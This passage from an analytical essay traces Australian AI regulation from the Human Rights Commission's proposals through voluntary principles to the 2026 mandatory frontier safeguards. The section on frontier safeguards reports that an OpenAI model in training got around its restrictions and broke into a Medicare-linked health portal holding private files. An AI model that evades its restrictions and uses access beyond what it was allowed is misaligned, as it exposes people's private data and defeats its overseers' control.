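Some criticisms of ethics also apply to human rights law. A right to privacy is about as abstract as a principle of privacy protection, and rights can conflict. Dawson and colleagues described a trial in which Indian police used facial recognition on 45,000 children in care institutions and identified 2,930 whom families or officials had registered as missing. The scan intruded on every child's privacy, but it gave some of them a chance to return to their families.

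*AI Global Governance*, a United Nations University article, argues that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives no guidance in such conflicts. On this view, people have to turn to moral and political philosophy, which can identify justifiable choices even when there is no single right answer. The article still values the Declaration for being clear and widely accepted.

But human rights law goes beyond the Declaration. Courts have developed a method for deciding when a government may limit a right such as privacy. Broadly, they ask whether the measure has a legal basis, pursues a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate to that aim. In the Indian case, a court could ask whether the police had a less intrusive way to find the children and what they did with the other scans. The police would have to justify themselves to a court with the power to stop them, though these questions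 don't produce an automatic answer.

Human rights law is more useful to judges than to engineers. No treaty specifies an acceptable error rate for a face-matching system, so human rights law alone would have difficulty meeting the Commission's own test of practicality. Farthing and colleagues relied on impact assessments, technical standards and "human rights by design" to turn rights into instructions. Yeung and colleagues thought international human rights standards were the most promising basis for dealing with "many (albeit not all)" of the concerns discussed as AI ethics.

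Another objection is that treaties bind governments, not companies. Farthing and colleagues replied that companies have obligations too, and cited the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. This overstates companies' obligations, because the Guiding Principles are not a treaty and a person cannot sue a company under them. A company that follows them does so voluntarily, much like one that adopts the AI Ethics Principles. The better reply is that governments have a duty under international law to protect people from abuses by others, and can meet it by legislating. Australia's discrimination Acts already turn a treaty right to equality into a duty on employers and banks.

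Domestic law was the hardest problem for the Australian Human Rights Commission, because Australia had no federal human rights act. When arguing for one elsewhere, the Commission itself called the country's protections an "inadequate legal patchwork" in which people could not get enforceable remedies. Critics could reasonably say that the Commission was comparing existing voluntary principles with binding rights that mostly did not exist. The Law Council of Australia and several civil liberties groups told the technology inquiry that a national charter or bill of rights would be the most effective protection.

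Even the charter model that the Commission put forward in 2023 would have left out much of the private sector. It would mainly have bound federal public bodies, so a bank's customers would still have needed other legislation. Most of the Final Report's proposals for binding rules did not require a charter, because Parliament could have adopted them by amending existing Acts or passing narrower ones. In Allens Hub's *Submission*, academics led by Lyria Bennett Moses, who had also reviewed Data61's paper, advised the Commission to treat its human rights work as part of a broader law reform project.

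Because binding rules would require new legislation, it makes sense to have voluntary principles in the meantime. But the lack of legislation is a poor reason to rely on them alone, since the Commission was asking for that legislation.

### The inquiry into ethical frameworks

In December 2019 the Australian Human Rights Commission proposed an independent inquiry into how effectively existing ethical frameworks protected human rights. The inquiry would also have considered improvements, such as merging similar frameworks or giving special legal status to those that met certain criteria. The Commission's *Human Rights and Technology Project Discussion Paper Submission Form* (2020) set out the proposal for comment.

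Commonwealth Bank and the Law Council were among those who supported an inquiry. Some submitters hoped it would reduce the number of overlapping frameworks, which are a particular nuisance for multinational companies. Opponents, including the legal academic Kimberlee Weatherall, were concerned that it would distract from the more urgent work of applying binding law to AI. Microsoft and KPMG were among those who suggested using existing research.

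The Commission dropped the idea in the Final Report, saying that recent research had reduced the need for a comprehensive inquiry. It proposed instead that the AI Safety Commissioner have the power to review particular frameworks from time to time.

The research the Commission cited could not show whether Australian banks or agencies that adopted the AI Ethics Principles treated people any differently. The ACM experiment was already a year old when the Commission proposed the inquiry, and it tested a professional code on individuals in the United States. The Berkman Klein review compared documents. An inquiry could have asked the banks and agencies directly, whereas the proposed reviews depended on the government first creating a new office.

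## Did the voluntary principles prove to be enough?

The government changed its position several times on whether voluntary principles were enough. In 2024 it proposed binding rules for high-risk AI, in 2025 it abandoned them, and in November 2026 it announced mandatory safeguards for companies that build the most advanced models. The evidence on the AI Ethics Principles is weak because it comes mostly from companies describing their own conduct.

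### What companies did with the Principles

The department published case studies from the trial that began in late 2019. Commonwealth Bank applied the Principles to Bill Sense, an app feature that predicts a customer's upcoming bills. NAB applied them to facial recognition used to check customers' identities.

Case studies like these can show whether a team found the Principles usable and where it wanted more detail, but they are poor evidence of whether customers were better off. The companies volunteered, so they probably took ethics more seriously than most. They also wrote about their own systems and had no similar systems built without the Principles for comparison.

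The research firm Fifth Quadrant produced the Responsible AI Index 2024 for the National AI Centre, the government body that helps businesses adopt AI. The firm surveyed 413 executives responsible for AI in their organisations and compared their general beliefs with the specific practices they reported. According to the government's summary, 78 per cent of businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but this was correct in only 29 per cent of cases.

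A gap this large suggests that many executives who sincerely endorse responsible AI don't know what it involves. But the executives were reporting on their own organisations, and nobody inspected the systems or asked customers how the companies had treated them. There was also no equivalent survey from before November 2019 and no comparison between companies that had adopted the Principles and those that had not, so the results can't show whether the Principles helped.

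Supporters of legislation could use the figures to argue that five years of voluntary principles had left most businesses well short of good practice, while people who preferred guidance could argue that businesses needed clearer instructions.

Medianet (2025) reported that Parliament's audit committee recommended adding detailed questions about the use and understanding of AI to the annual survey of federal public servants. The committee also wanted a working group set up within 12 months to consider what mandatory rules and legislation would be needed for government AI.

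### The 2024 proposal for mandatory guardrails

In June 2023 the industry department opened a consultation called *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, which drew about 500 submissions. In its interim response in January 2024, the government accepted that existing law probably did not adequately address the known risks of AI. It said it would consider mandatory safeguards for high-risk uses and let low-risk uses develop largely unimpeded.

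On 5 September 2024 the government published two lists of ten guardrails. One was the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which organisations could start using at once, and the other was a proposal for compulsory guardrails in high-risk settings. Nine of the ten were nearly identical in both lists, including managing risks, testing systems, keeping records and making human oversight possible. The tenth voluntary guardrail asked organisations to engage with the people their systems affected, while the tenth mandatory one would have required an assessment of whether the organisation had complied.

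Two of the shared guardrails came close to what the Commission had wanted for individuals. Organisations would have to tell people about decisions made with AI and give them a way to challenge its use or its results. The government also proposed to judge whether a use was high-risk partly by its effects on human rights and by whether it had legal or similarly significant effects on a person, which nearly matches the Commission's definition of an AI-informed decision.

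The guardrails would have given Mara, the invented loan applicant, a way to challenge the bank's decision if lending counted as high-risk. The Commission's numbered recommendations did not offer her that. The guardrails would not have given her a tribunal that could reconsider the loan, and how she could enforce them would have depended on the legislation. The government was still choosing between amending existing Acts, passing a framework Act and passing a single AI Act for the whole economy.

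Edward Santow, who had led the Commission's technology project, helped develop the voluntary standard while at the University of Technology Sydney's Human Technology Institute. His involvement was consistent with the Final Report, which had called for practical guidance alongside law, and the standard came out on the same day as a proposal for legislation.

Two months later, the Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), chaired by the Labor senator Tony Sheldon, made 13 recommendations. The main one was for dedicated legislation covering high-risk uses across the whole economy, with a list of examples that Parliament could leave open-ended, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*.

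The committee wanted that list to include general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. This departed from the Commission's technology-neutral approach in 2021. General-purpose models can be dangerous before anyone has used them to make a decision, so a law covering them has to address how companies build and test them.

The committee's Coalition members dissented. In *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds set out their view that the governance of AI was one of the century's greatest policy challenges. The members wanted to protect cyber security, intellectual property, national security and democratic institutions without limiting the opportunities AI offered.

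### The return to voluntary measures

The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy and is separate from the Australian Human Rights Commission, argued for restraint in regulating AI. In an interim report in August 2025, it estimated that AI could add more than $116 billion to the Australian economy over a decade. It recommended that the government pause work on the mandatory guardrails until it had finished checking existing laws for gaps, and treat AI-specific rules as a last resort.

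Checking for gaps first is sensible, but the Australian Human Rights Commission had already identified several in 2021. The $116 billion was an estimate of what AI might contribute, not of how much the guardrails would reduce that contribution. A requirement to tell loan applicants about AI might cost very little.

In October 2025 the National AI Centre released the Guidance for AI Adoption, which condensed the ten voluntary guardrails into six practices: deciding who is accountable, understanding impacts, managing risks, sharing essential information, testing and monitoring systems, and keeping humans in control. The Centre added resources such as AI policy templates that small firms can edit. The Commission had complained that developers could not work from abstractions, and the Guidance addressed this better than the 2019 Principles did. But companies could still ignore the Guidance without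 penalty, so it did not resolve the complaint about enforcement.

The government settled its position in the National AI Plan, released on 2 December 2025. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, said established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. The chapter also promised to encourage responsible use "including through voluntary measures and shared guidance", and said the government would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary. The news site New Kerala reported that the government had abandoned the ten mandatory safeguards and would not introduce dedicated AI legislation.

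This was close to what Microsoft had recommended to the Commission's inquiry, but well short of the AI Act the Commission called for that year.

Alongside voluntary measures, the plan pointed to enforceable industry codes under the Online Safety Act and criminal offences for sharing sexual deepfakes. It also cited a Treasury review, which found that buyers of AI products had the same strong protections as buyers of traditional ones. Those protections help someone who buys a faulty AI product, but they do much less for a job applicant whom an employer's software ranks low, because the applicant has bought nothing.

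The plan also created an AI Safety Institute, which partly resembles the AI Safety Commissioner the Commission wanted. The Institute tests advanced models and shares technical knowledge with existing regulators. The Australian Government (2026) gave the Institute's budget as $29.8 million over four years and stated that it "will not be a regulator". Unlike the office the Commission proposed, the Institute is part of the government, so it seems less suited to auditing government systems.

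On 1 April 2026, some 16 months after the Senate committee's final report, the government tabled its response. The government answered the recommendations in groups and did not take up the request for a dedicated Act. Its response on regulation largely repeated the National AI Plan.

### A framework for automated government decisions

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese changed direction on 15 July 2026, when the Australian Government promised "Australian Standards for AI" in the release *AI in Australia's interests*. According to Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year*, Albanese said the standards would be "clear, consistent, and mandatory", but added that the government would not try to legislate for every possible risk. SBS described the announcement as a move away from a "light-touch approach" to regulation.

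The standards were to cover education and training, workplace rights and productivity, and the government also wanted data centres to pay for the extra water they used. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) says the government planned a single national framework and expected to put supporting legislation before Parliament in early 2027. SBS noted that the prime minister had given few details, so it is too early to say whether the standards will give people any rights over decisions made about them.

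A joint ministerial release five days later was more relevant to the Commission's concerns. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* included a framework "to better regulate the use of automated decision-making within federal agencies". Henry Fraser, a law academic at Queensland University of Technology, welcomed the renewed energy around AI governance.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had already called for such a framework in July 2023, and the government had accepted its two recommendations on automated decisions. Under the first, people affected by an automated decision would have a clear path to review, and agencies would explain the process in plain language and make their business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. The second was for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

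These ideas closely match the Australian Human Rights Commission's 2021 recommendations for government. A framework that followed them would let Tom, the hypothetical applicant for a disability payment, find out how the department's software had treated his medical evidence and use that information at a tribunal.

In April 2026 the government said that the Attorney-General's Department was still developing the framework for automated decisions after public submissions, roundtables and meetings with agencies. The framework would be "technology-neutral" and include safeguards and transparency requirements. In July the ministers were still promising to develop it. Three years after the Royal Commission reported, no general statute governed agencies' automated decisions.

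### Mandatory safeguards for frontier AI

A different kind of incident led to the binding rules that moved fastest in late 2026. In June, an OpenAI model still in training got around its restrictions and broke into a health statistics portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance system. The breach included a section that held private files. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, when it wrote to a general email inbox that officials checked only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026).

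Parliament had appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in August, before the breach became public. In October, the committee wrote to Albanese asking for independent experts inside leading AI companies, who would report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again for the breach and said the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

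Kwon's statement weakens a common argument against regulation, since a company that would have to follow the rule was willing to accept it. The episode also shows a practical advantage of law, because a legal reporting duty can set a deadline and specify who must receive the report, though it can't make a company notice a breach any sooner.

On 10 November Albanese announced legislation that would set safety and security standards for all frontier AI companies (developers of the most advanced models) operating in Australia. They would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security during development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents. A new regulator would enforce the rules with significant penalties.

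The government released a rapid review of the breach on the same day. Its 18 recommendations included considering mandatory reporting of cyber incidents and of "misaligned behavior", and applying criminal penalties to the worst failures to comply. Albanese said the government had accepted all 18, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

This was a clear judgement that voluntary commitments were not enough for frontier companies. The new regulator would be stronger in one way than the AI Safety Commissioner that the Commission had proposed, because it could penalise companies directly. But its scope is narrower. It mainly addresses the danger that a powerful model, or someone misusing one, will cause serious harm such as a cyber attack.

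A bank that scores loan applicants with its own software is not a frontier AI company, so the announced rules would not require it to tell Mara that it had used AI, give her reasons or let her object. People would benefit from better protection of their health records, and testing might expose some faults in models that banks and agencies later adapt. But a model can pass a security evaluation and still be biased when a company uses it to choose between job applicants.

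The safeguards were not yet law in early December 2026, and bills were expected in 2027. The joint committee made more than 40 recommendations in its November final report, and it too wanted an AI safety regulator. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* says that witnesses described AI as something management imposed on staff. The committee asked the government to encourage employers to consult workers before introducing AI tools. Participation is one of the five elements of the Commission's human rights approach, but the committee did not ask for a legal duty to consult.

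### The privacy changes

Parliament had already passed one binding rule on automated decisions, in a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of substantially automated decisions they make that affect people's rights or interests, and what kinds of personal information they use in them. The duty applies to companies as well as federal agencies, though the Act exempts most businesses with an annual turnover of $3 million or less.

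This rule does concern individuals affected by decisions, and it gives legal force to part of the transparency principle, but it is much weaker than the notice the Commission wanted. Mara could read in her bank's privacy policy that it assesses home loans with software that draws on income and spending records. The bank would not have to contact her about her own application or explain her score. She would have to think of checking the policy, and most people who have just been refused a loan probably wouldn't.

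A 2022 review of the Privacy Act had proposed a right more useful to Mara, to request meaningful information about how an organisation had made a substantially automated decision. In April 2026 the government said it was considering this as part of its work on automated decisions in government services. If it limits the right to those services, the right would cover Tom but not Mara. A second round of privacy reform was at the consultation stage in July.

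The 2024 legislation also created a right to sue for serious invasions of privacy, which took effect in June 2025. Parliament limited it to intentional or reckless invasions, making it narrower than the right the Commission had recommended. Someone whose employer secretly filmed them and fed the footage to an AI system might have a case. Mara probably would not, because the bank used information she had given it to assess her loan.
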